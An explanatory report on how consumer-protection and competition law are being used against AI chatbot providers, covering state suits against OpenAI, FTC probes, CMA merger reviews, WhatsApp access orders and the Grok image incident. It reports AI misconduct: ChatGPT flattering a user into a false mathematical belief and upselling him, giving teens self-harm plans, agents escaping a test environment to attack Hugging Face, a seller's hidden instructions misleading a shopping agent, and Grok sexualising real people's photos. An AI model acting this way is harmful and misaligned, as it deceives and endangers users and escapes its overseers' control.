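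The FTC set the order aside in December 2025. By then Andrew Ferguson, one of the two dissenters, was its chairman. According to Mufarrige, neither original argument had a legal basis. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr itself supplied deceptive marketing, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it knew or had reason to know any particular customer would break the law. The unfairness claim lacked facts showing that injury was likely and did not account for the tool's benefits.

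The point about knowledge is reasonable, since a word processor can also write a fake review. It is less convincing when a function dedicated to reviews adds invented experiences, because an honest customer would have to delete them. The decision matters more for general-purpose models than for Rytr. A provider whose model can write almost anything can nearly always point to lawful uses, so the FTC would now struggle to hold the provider responsible for a scam that a customer wrote with it. The decision does not protect a provider from cases about its own advertising, or about harm that its chatbot does directly to its users.

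### From warning letters to lawsuits

The states began by writing to AI developers in August 2025, when 44 attorneys general said they would use all their authority to protect children from "predatory artificial intelligence products", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *Federal and State Regulators Target AI Chatbots and Intimate Imagery* (2025). The same month, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sent legal demands for information to several companies, accusing them of marketing chatbots as mental health aids.

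In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent a second letter to companies including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI, asking them to build in safeguards for vulnerable users. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of the 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the subpoena demands OpenAI's records on advertising, how it keeps users engaged, consumer and health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

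On 1 June, without waiting for the documents, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own courts. Texas sued on 23 October and California in mid-November.

There have been fewer separate investigations than suits. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the eight states coordinated their filings, share the same lawyers and use large identical passages. Texas also appears to have borrowed from Florida. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) quotes passages from the Texas petition that also appear in Florida's complaint, including one that accuses OpenAI of "a web of deceit". Filing in separate courts still gives the states several chances to win, because one judge could accept an argument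 that another rejects.

Politics also played some part in the timing and the choice of target. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), whereas 42 attorneys general began the suit against Meta over children and social media in 2023. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) notes that Paxton, in Texas, was running for the US Senate with the support of Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. None of this makes the allegations false, and the wider group of 42 states may yet sue based on what the subpoena produces.

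### Florida's theory of harm

Florida's 83-page complaint has ten counts. Four rely on the state's consumer law, and the others on negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The underlying argument runs in four steps:

1. OpenAI tells the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT is safe and reliable.
2. OpenAI knows that it is neither.
3. OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users, imitate emotion and prolong conversations, because longer use brings in training data and paying subscribers.
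4. As a result, some users come to harm, including suicide, violence, delusions, dependence and weaker critical thinking.

For the first step, Florida cites a LinkedIn post in which OpenAI stated that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". This is the state's most useful example of advertising because it is more specific than OpenAI's general statements that safety is core to its mission, addresses a danger parents care about, and could affect whether they let a child use the product. Florida contrasts the claim with a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning, then detailed plans for drug use, severe dieting or self-injury. It also wrote suicide notes for an invented 13-year-old girl.

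The complaint also describes the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. His family alleges in its lawsuit that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide and discouraged him from leaving a sign that someone might have noticed. If a court accepts that account, a claim that the product is safe for teenagers by default would look very bad. But the court would still have to decide what "by default" meant, and whether the post appeared before or after the failures it allegedly concealed.

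The third step, on design and profit, has weaker support. Florida cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. That does not show that the agreement was wrong, since many questions deserve a yes. The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian, is stronger evidence. Over several weeks, ChatGPT persuaded him he had made a great mathematical discovery. It also told him he would need the paid version to continue, and he bought it. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages. This links flattery to revenue in one case. The states will probably need internal documents of the kind the 42-state subpoena demands to show that OpenAI planned it that way.

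Much of the remaining evidence comes from newspapers, other people's lawsuits and academic studies, some of which cover several chatbots. This is normal for a complaint, which sets out what the state intends to prove.

The hardest part of the unfairness count may be whether users could have avoided the harm. Florida argues that they could not, because OpenAI makes no effort to tell the public about the dangers. That is overstated, since ChatGPT displays a general warning that it can make mistakes, and OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A better argument for Florida is that the warning does not mention emotional dependence, and that the parental controls work only if a family links the child's account to a parent's. A teenager who doesn't want a parent to see the account has a reason not to link it.

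The court will also have to weigh benefits. Florida claims that ChatGPT's harms outweigh any benefit, which is hard to believe of a product that a very large number of people use every week for homework, translation and code. The state could make a much stronger case without that claim, by comparing ChatGPT as it is with a version that has reliable age checks and a firmer response to talk of suicide, and asking what users would lose by the change.

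### The other complaints and OpenAI's reply

The October suits make similar claims about safety and reliability. Bernard and Hendrix list bad medical and tax advice among the alleged harms. They also describe a second group of claims, that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. The states allege that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety, citing the age rating it gave its app and a promise they say it broke to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The age rating plainly matters to parents, but the promise may not count as material, since few people would choose a chatbot because of it.

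OpenAI denies that it neglects safety. It told reporters that it had built age-specific protections "that many other AI products lack", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls, in August 2026. According to company figures reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and on average they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it.

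Those figures are relevant to the product's benefits but are of little use in judging the harm. If one teenager in a hundred spent five hours a day with ChatGPT, that would add only three minutes to the average. The states are chiefly concerned with this small group of heavy users, and OpenAI presumably knows how many there are.

OpenAI could cite the improvements to argue that a court order is unnecessary, but the states may present each new safeguard as proof that a safer design was possible from the start.

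### The FTC's investigation

On 15 October, the day after the eight states sued, Axios reported that the FTC had issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It had opened the investigation over the summer and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Unlike the FTC's 2025 study of companion chatbots, this investigation can lead directly to a case.

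Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC had apparently brought no case against either company by early December.

This is a change of tone from March, when Mufarrige called promoting American AI innovation a top priority and criticised enforcement based only on what a technology might do. The two positions are compatible if the FTC limits its cases to incidents that have happened and promises companies have made. A case based on the general danger of advanced models would be hard to reconcile with the FTC's reasons for withdrawing the Rytr order.

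The FTC also has less power than the states to obtain money from companies. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had relied on for decades does not let it recover consumers' losses from section 5 violations. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the FTC again asked Congress to restore this power. The agency also generally cannot seek a civil penalty for a first violation of section 5, but it can obtain an order and then penalties if the company breaks it. Some narrower laws allow penalties for a first violation, such as the federal children's privacy law, under which Disney paid $10 million over mislabelled videos.

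An FTC order could matter more to a provider than a fine, because it applies nationwide and typically lasts 20 years. It might require OpenAI or Anthropic to test every safety claim before making it and to keep records of the tests.

### What counts as one violation

Arkansas is seeking $10,000 for each violation and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. As an invented example, suppose that 500,000 of the state's roughly three million people use ChatGPT, that each has had 50 conversations, and that OpenAI ran 100 misleading advertisements there. Before any additional penalties, the total would be $1 million if the court counted advertisements, $5 billion if it counted users, and $250 billion if it counted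 conversations.

| One violation is | Number | Maximum penalty at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement | 100 | $1 million |
| A user | 500,000 | $5 billion |
| A conversation | 25 million | $250 billion |

If 20,000 of those users were older or disabled people whom ChatGPT had hurt, counting by user would add $200 million. The figure for conversations is nearly a fifth of OpenAI's value, which Texas puts at over $1.4 trillion. A court is unlikely to impose a penalty that large, because most conversations harm nobody and the state would have to connect each one to a deceptive or unfair practice.

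Florida can ask for up to $10,000 per violation if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state alleges that ChatGPT has "millions of users" there, including tens of thousands under 13. If each user counted as one violation, the maximum for two million users would be $20 billion. For the claims about collecting young children's data, the maximum for 20,000 children would be $200 million.

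Arkansas courts have dealt with how to count violations before. In 2012 a judge there imposed about $1.2 billion in penalties on a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary for playing down the risks of the drug Risperdal. Nearly all of that was for Medicaid fraud, at $5,000 for each of 238,874 prescriptions. The other $11.4 million was under the state's consumer law, at $2,500 for each of 4,569 copies of a misleading letter to doctors. In 2014 the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned both penalties for reasons unrelated to how the violations were counted. Counting copies of a letter resembles counting views of an advertisement, while counting prescriptions is closer to counting conversations with a language model.

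Judges can also set the amount per violation well below the maximum. In a California case over pelvic mesh implants, a judge counted about 275,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson and set the penalty at $1,250 for each, half the maximum. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million.

The sums collected so far over false claims about AI are small by comparison. DoNotPay, Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a total of $593,000, about what Arkansas could demand for 60 violations. Cleo AI, a money app with a chatbot, agreed to pay the FTC $17 million in 2025, but that case was about misleading offers of cash advances, not the chatbot's answers. OpenAI has not yet paid anything as a result of the state suits.

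A settlement is the most likely way for the states to obtain a large sum. In August 2026, almost three years after the main multistate suit began, Meta settled claims by nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Levy reports that Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. A settlement with OpenAI could therefore also affect providers that nobody has sued.

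### Agents that deal with customers

British consumer law has a similar structure. It bans misleading statements and omissions that could affect a consumer's decision, as well as aggressive practices. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a company broke this law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first going to court.

In March 2026 the CMA published work on AI agents, which can do tasks such as comparing offers, making purchases or handling refunds. It said agents could save consumers time and find them better deals, but it also saw risks from errors, manipulation and agents that serve someone else's interests. In accompanying guidance, the CMA told businesses that they are responsible for what their AI agents do, as they would be for an employee's actions, even if another company supplied the agent. It advised businesses to tell customers when they are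 dealing with AI, design and train agents to follow consumer law, check how the agents perform, and fix problems quickly.

Suppose a shop's AI agent tells a customer that she cannot return a coat she bought online and received three days ago, although British law generally gives her 14 days to cancel. The shop can't escape responsibility by blaming the model's provider. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot said.

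This gives a clear answer about deployers, but a less clear one when the agent works for the customer. If she asks a general chatbot to buy her a coat and it chooses a bad one because the seller hid instructions to AI agents on its web page, the seller has misled the software with text she never saw. British law judges a practice by its effect on the average consumer, a test written with people in mind. The CMA could still pursue the seller for affecting her purchase, or the provider if it had advertised an agent that always finds the best deal. The case against the provider would be easier if it took an undisclosed commission from the seller, because most customers would want to know about that.

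The guidance adds no new duties. It is useful because it removes an excuse before a case arises, whereas American authorities have mostly removed it through lawsuits.

### How far consumer law stretches

California's suit is the least like a typical consumer protection case. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. California alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that the agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

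The victim was another AI company, not a ChatGPT user who had relied on an advertisement. California can still sue under its unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and for public nuisance. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it conducted such tests under strict control, so the case is partly about deception. The penalties might be small. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if each of, say, 500 agents counted as one violation, the maximum would be $1.25 million. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more.

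Several other states want such orders. Arkansas has asked a court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. Florida asked a court in September to halt ChatGPT's development while the state's case proceeds. Texas wants independent safety reviews and a ban on ChatGPT for minors, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026).

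Orders like these would let consumer law prevent harm, although the states first need a plausible case that OpenAI has already broken the law or is about to. Consumer law would be hard to use against a provider that had caused no visible injury and made no promises, even if its next model were more dangerous than OpenAI's. The law also gives providers a reason to say less. If a published safety policy can become evidence of deception, a cautious lawyer may advise replacing "we test every model for this risk" with something too vague to enforce. Unfairness law limits that tactic, because silence about a serious danger can leave users unable to avoid it, but the authority has to prove much more in an unfairness case.

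Consumer law is also poorly suited to dealing with individual bad answers. An attorney general who received a complaint about one would look for a pattern before suing. A chatbot that advises most people well but a few badly might pass both tests if its provider had been honest about the risk.

The requests for court orders also raise the question of whether judges are competent to rule on them. Among other orders, Arkansas wants one barring OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that the models will act in line with human values. Researchers do not agree on how to show that, and a county judge would have to decide what evidence was enough.

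## Reviewing competition in the chatbot market

Competition law, unlike consumer law, is concerned with whether people who use a chatbot could choose a different one. The relevant long-established parts are merger control, which lets an authority review deals that bring two companies under common control, and the law on abuse of dominance, which forbids a company with great market power from using that power to exclude competitors. Since January 2025, Britain's CMA has also been able to write special rules for the largest digital firms.

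### Where power over chatbots comes from

A provider needs computing power, data and a way to reach users, and a few companies control much of each. Training a large model takes huge numbers of specialised chips linked together. In January 2025 the CMA provisionally found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have strong positions in renting out this kind of computing. All three also develop models, so each could favour its own products or charge competitors more.

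Much training data comes from the open web, but some of the most useful is private, such as Google's records of what people search for and which results they click. Access to users may matter even more, because someone who finds an assistant already built into WhatsApp or Word may never install another. Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Authority launches sector inquiry into artificial intelligence* reports that the authority believes general-purpose models worsen these problems, including the difficulty of switching.

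A company can also gain influence over a developer without buying it. Typically, a cloud company invests several billion dollars, the developer agrees to spend much of the money on that company's computing services, and the investor gets rights to use or sell the models. The developer keeps its own board and name. Legislators wrote merger law mainly for purchases, so authorities have had to work out whether it covers these arrangements.

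### The British merger reviews

The CMA has to establish three things before it can examine a completed deal's effect on competition:

1. **Control has increased.** The lowest level is material influence over a company's commercial policy, the next is the ability to determine that policy (de facto control), and the highest is full legal control. Moving up a level counts as a new merger.
2. **The deal is big enough in Britain.** The target's UK turnover must exceed £100 million (£70 million before 2025), or the two companies must together supply at least 25% of some product or service, with the deal adding to that share.
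3. **The deal is recent.** The CMA normally has four months from the deal's completion or from when its main facts became public, whichever is later.

Only then does the CMA ask whether the deal substantially lessens competition. Four of its five AI partnership cases never got that far.

| Deal | Date of decision | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No material influence, so no power to review |
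| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | A merger, but no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Too small in Britain, so no power to review |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence, so no power to review |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Material influence since 2019 but no later move to control, so no power to review |

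The Inflection decision stretched merger law furthest. In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and licensed its models, but did not buy the company. The CMA still decided that Microsoft had acquired a business, made up of the team and its know-how. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had very few British users and had struggled to keep them. Hiring a competitor's staff instead of buying its shares therefore doesn't exempt a company from review.

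Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic failed both size tests. The first test counts only the target's British sales, and Anthropic's were below the £70 million that then applied. The second test requires that the two companies together supply at least 25% of a product or service in Britain, and that the deal increase that share. Amazon had a large share of British cloud computing, but Anthropic did not sell cloud computing. Both companies supplied AI models, but their combined share was below 25%. The CMA therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon had gained material influence over Anthropic. Amazon invested another $4 billion two months later.

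Parliament has since narrowed this gap. Since January 2025 the CMA can also review a deal if one company alone has a 33% share of some British market and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to Britain. The CMA has estimated Amazon's share of British cloud infrastructure at 30% to 40%, so the same investment might now pass the size test. The CMA would still have to show that the investment gave Amazon at least material influence.

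### Why $13 billion escaped review

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was more than three times as large, and the obstacle to review was different. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) gives the fullest account. Microsoft first invested in July 2019, with $1 billion, and accepts that it has had material influence since then. Its control increased at that point, but OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain, and the CMA saw no reason to investigate. A company with no British sales fails the turnover test and would usually add nothing to a share of supply. The four-month time limit then expired.

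Microsoft invested about $12 billion more in OpenAI in 2021 and 2023. It sent the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a briefing note about the 2023 deal, which accounted for $10 billion of that. The CMA decided not to investigate because Microsoft already had material influence over OpenAI and the new agreements had not given it a higher level of control.

The CMA changed its mind after November 2023. That month, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who wished to follow, and the board reinstated him within days. Microsoft's part in this suggested that it might now control OpenAI's policy. The CMA was concerned that Microsoft could restrict competitors' access to OpenAI's models in markets where Microsoft was already strong, such as cloud computing and office software. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft did not even have material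 influence, but later described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs.

By March 2025 OpenAI's British revenue probably exceeded the £100 million threshold. Its worldwide revenue in 2024 was about $3.5 billion, so 4% of that from Britain would have been enough. But the CMA found that Microsoft had only "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI. It gave particular weight to changes announced in January 2025, which let OpenAI get more of its computing elsewhere. Microsoft's control had increased earlier, when OpenAI's British revenue was too small, and was no longer increasing by the time OpenAI was large enough.

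The CMA said its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. Its merger director, Joel Bamford, made the same point on LinkedIn, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. Critics quoted in TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* suspected that government pressure to promote growth had influenced the outcome. Six weeks earlier, ministers had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. The timing gives some support to that suspicion, but the published reasoning is enough to justify the decision. The CMA's 15-month review is easier to criticise, because the partnership changed while officials were studying it.

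Investment rules can let a government undo a deal without finding any loss of competition. In April 2026, China's economic planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its completed $2 billion purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore. According to *All Eyes on AI* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the agency relied on the technology's Chinese origin, the founders' nationality and the company's past ties to Chinese data.

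### The FTC's study of partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC used the same power as in its later study of companion chatbots to send orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The orders covered three of the same partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC asked for the agreements and the reasons for them. It also asked how the partnerships affected decisions on new products, what the partners discussed at regular meetings, and what they had told foreign governments.

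FTC staff published their report on 17 January 2025, just under a year later. They described investors with rights to share in revenue, to be consulted on some decisions and to restrict the developer's dealings with others. Developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The staff warned that other developers might find it harder to get computing power and skilled engineers, that developers in the partnerships might find it costly to switch cloud providers, and that the cloud companies might learn technical and commercial secrets unavailable to their competitors.

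The report did not find that anyone had broken the law, and it imposed no duties. It was useful because it showed how influence can come from a supply contract as well as from shares. It came out three days before President Trump took office, so decisions about any cases fell to new leadership.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Disputes over access to users have moved faster. In March 2025 Meta built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, and that July the Italian competition authority opened an investigation. The authority first suspected Meta of tying (using a strong position in one product to push customers into taking another), because WhatsApp users had received Meta AI without asking for it.

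On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced new terms for businesses that connect their systems to WhatsApp. The terms, which were to take full effect by 15 January 2026, barred other companies' general-purpose assistants from the service. People could still message a shop's customer service bot on WhatsApp, but the only general-purpose assistant there would be Meta's.

Four authorities imposed interim measures to keep WhatsApp open while they investigated.

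| Authority | Interim measure | Days after the new terms appeared | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 24 December 2025 | 70 | Closed in June 2026, when the EU took over |
| Brazil | 12 January 2026 | 89 | Upheld on 4 March; fine for non-compliance upheld in April |
| Turkey | Announced 5 June 2026 | 233 | Meta had one month to open WhatsApp to competitors |
| European Commission | 9 June 2026 | 237 | Meta said it would appeal; main investigation continues |

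The European Commission can impose interim measures only if it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains why it found both. WhatsApp appeared to dominate consumer messaging in Europe, and Meta appeared to have abused that position by shutting competing assistants out of a system that it had built for outside businesses and had previously let them use. The market for assistants was growing so quickly that smaller companies could be gone before a final decision.

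Meta tried to settle the matter by readmitting competing assistants for a fee from 4 March 2026, and in May it offered a free month, according to Hancock in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Commission concluded that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. It ordered Meta to restore the old terms, which included free access, within five working days and to keep them until the case ends, or for three years at most. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

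This was the second order of its kind in the EU since the current rules took effect in 2004. The first, against the chipmaker Broadcom, was in 2019.

Meta replied that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a product for free that European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This is a fair complaint about who benefits, but it does not answer the charge that Meta excluded rivals. A lower fee might have dealt with both concerns, but the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, did not explain at the announcement how low it would have to be.

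Meta also argued that competitors did not need WhatsApp. ChatGPT's success supports this, since it gained most of its users through its own app and website. The argument is weaker for small companies such as LuzIA and Zapia, whose complaint in November 2025 began the Brazilian case. A start-up that reaches people on WhatsApp doesn't have to persuade them to download another app. PPC Land's *Brazil blocks Meta's WhatsApp AI chatbot ban in surprise move* (2026) reports from the authority's technical note that 99% of Brazilian smartphone owners have WhatsApp and 97% open it daily or almost daily.

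In Brazil, Meta also argued that chatbots could overload WhatsApp's systems, but the tribunal of CADE, the country's competition authority, upheld the interim measure. A federal court had issued an injunction in Meta's challenge to the measure, but later lifted the injunction and found the measure proportionate. In April 2026, CADE's tribunal also upheld a fine on Meta for disobeying the measure and decided that chatbots must be able to operate without extra charges. The Brazilian and European authorities both refused to let Meta replace its ban on chatbots with a fee.

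Italy's Meta case ended differently from its data protection case against OpenAI, because the authority that took over clearly had power over the conduct and was ready to use it. The Commission had at first left Italy out of its investigation. MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026) explains that the Italian authority lost jurisdiction when the Commission extended the investigation to Italy in April 2026. Italy closed its case on 8 June, and the Commission issued its order the next day.

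None of the four orders decides whether Meta broke the law. Ribera hopes to reach a final EU decision within the three years, which could mean as late as June 2029. Most people may have settled on an assistant by then, so the temporary order could matter more than the final decision.

### Google's AI answers in search

Google puts AI Overviews, summaries written by its Gemini model, above its ordinary search results. It also offers AI Mode, a conversational version of search. Both use material from other people's websites. A newspaper that blocks Google's search crawler disappears from the results, so if that is the only way to keep its articles out of the summaries, it has little practical choice but to allow their use.

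On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google abuses its dominance when it uses publishers' and YouTube content for AI. It is examining whether publishers can refuse this use without losing search traffic, and whether Google pays them properly. It is also examining YouTube, where Google can train its models on videos but the site's terms bar other developers from doing the same.

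Turkey acted on the first of these points before finishing its investigation. Its Competition Board opened a preliminary inquiry on 27 August 2026, adopted interim measures on 8 October, and announced them on 2 November. The measures require Google to treat news publishers without discrimination, offer terms that reflect the economic value of their content, and let them decide on AI use without losing visibility elsewhere on Google. Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*, points out that the announcement sets no deadline and prescribes no technical method. The requirement on economic value will be especially hard to enforce, because nobody has established what an article is worth to an AI summary.

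These are mainly disputes between Google and publishers, but the Turkish authority is also asking whether the two features exclude other AI chatbots. A publisher loses little by blocking a competing chatbot's crawler or demanding payment for access. If it would lose too much by doing the same to Google, Google gets free access to content that its competitors have to pay for. A real right to refuse would reduce that advantage, though users might get worse summaries if many good newspapers used it.

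### Special rules for the largest firms in Britain

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can give a large company strategic market status in a particular digital activity. It must find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance. It has nine months to decide. Designation lets the CMA impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for that company, even if the company has done nothing wrong. These rules can apply before a new product becomes established, whereas an abuse case concerns past conduct.

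The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, an exclusion the CMA promised to keep under review. The CMA can therefore write rules for an AI answer on Google's results page, but not for the same answer in the Gemini app. In January 2026 it proposed a rule that would let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. Ten months after the designation, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine under its online safety law. The two decisions do not conflict legally, but they show how little agreement there is on what separates a search engine from a chatbot.

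Later in October 2025 the CMA designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. A company that runs a phone's operating system can decide which assistant a button opens and which other apps that assistant can control.

On 14 May 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into Microsoft's workplace software, covering Windows, Word, Excel, Teams and its AI assistant, Copilot. The CMA counted more than 15 million commercial users in Britain and asked whether bundling, default settings and poor compatibility with other products limited their choice. On 16 October it proposed to designate Microsoft as having strategic market status, and its final decision is due in February 2027.

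In *Anonymous provider of AI services* (2026), a competitor complains that many Microsoft licences come with free access to Copilot Chat. Competitors have to persuade companies that already have an assistant inside Word to pay for a second one, even if the second is better. Bundling saves customers money today, so banning it could be unpopular. The CMA could instead require Microsoft to let other assistants work with a customer's documents and emails as easily as Copilot does.

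The CMA has been more cautious about computing power, and for now Britain is closer to regulating AI assistants built into spreadsheets than the data centres on which competing assistants run. In July 2025 the CMA's inquiry group recommended that it consider designating Amazon and Microsoft in cloud services. In March 2026 its board decided not to prioritise this, as Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* describes, and the two companies announced changes of their own. By October the CMA thought further action could improve customers' choice.

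### Whether more competition makes chatbots safer

Competition law has no standard for deciding whether a model is dangerous. When the CMA examined Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, it was concerned about who could get access to the models rather than what the models might do. An authority can consider safety as an aspect of quality. If two providers merged and then cut their testing because customers had nowhere else to go, the authority could count that as harm. But it would need to know how much testing was enough, and competition law doesn't specify this.

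Under the WhatsApp orders, a general-purpose assistant that gives a 15-year-old girl tips on hiding a diet has the same claim to access as one that tells her where to get help. Meta can presumably still enforce its other terms, but an authority would be suspicious, sometimes rightly, if a dominant company cited safety as a reason to exclude a competitor.

Some people fear that opening the market could make models more dangerous. A provider that spends three months testing a model may lose customers to one that spends three weeks. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In April 2025 the company reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An authority that helps more companies get computing power and users may add to this pressure and leave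 safety regulators with more developers to watch.

A chatbot provider can neglect safety even without competitive pressure, and customers with no alternative would have to put up with it. Where there are alternatives, a hospital can leave a provider after a serious failure, and a regulator can suspend one chatbot, as Italy did in 2023, with less disruption to the public. Competitors also have a motive to find and publicise each other's faults. These benefits are smaller if the alternatives all run on the same few models.

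I think the effect of competition depends on what customers can judge for themselves. Parents can compare age checks, and a bank can measure how often an assistant makes mistakes about the bank's products, so competition should improve both. But hardly anyone outside a company can tell whether it properly tested a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, so competition rewards speed over careful testing unless some other law sets a minimum standard.

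Competition law can also hinder providers from setting that minimum themselves. If the leading companies agreed to delay their next models for six months, they would be limiting what they sell, which cartel law generally forbids them to do by agreement. EU and British law allow exceptions when an agreement brings benefits that consumers share and restricts competition no more than necessary, but the companies would have to prove this. Sharing details of a new way to bypass safeguards would be much easier to defend. The CMA published guidance in 2023 on how competitors can cooperate on environmental goals. With similar guidance on AI safety, providers would know which agreements they could make without risking a fine.

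## Dividing the work among regulators

The GDPR has a rule for choosing between national authorities that enforce the same law, but it is much less clear who acts when several laws apply to one chatbot. At least eight authorities took up the sexualised images that people made with Grok in early 2026, more than for any other chatbot incident described so far.

### The Grok images

Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. It has its own account on X, where users can address it in public. In late December 2025, people began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, by asking Grok to undress the person or put them in a bikini. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly in the same thread.

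*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated this figure by extrapolating from a sample of pictures that appeared to show children. Some of those pictures might not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
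| 5 January | Ofcom | Contacted X and asked for an explanation |
| 9 January | X | Limited the Grok account's image-making to paying subscribers |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 January | X | Announced that the Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes |
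| 23 January | Malaysia | Lifted its block |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation into X under the DSA |
| 1 February | Indonesia | Lifted its block, on conditions |
| 3 February | ICO | Opened an investigation into X and xAI under data protection law |
| 17 February | Ireland's DPC | Announced an inquiry into X under the GDPR |
| 11 June | Canada's privacy commissioner | Found that the images broke Canadian privacy law |
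| 14 October | Ofcom | Narrowed its investigation |

X made its main change before the European Commission, the ICO or the DPC had opened a case. By then it faced two national blocks, Ofcom's investigation and a lot of bad publicity, and California was starting an inquiry. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, attributes the change to the mounting pressure as a whole, and it would be hard to single out one cause.

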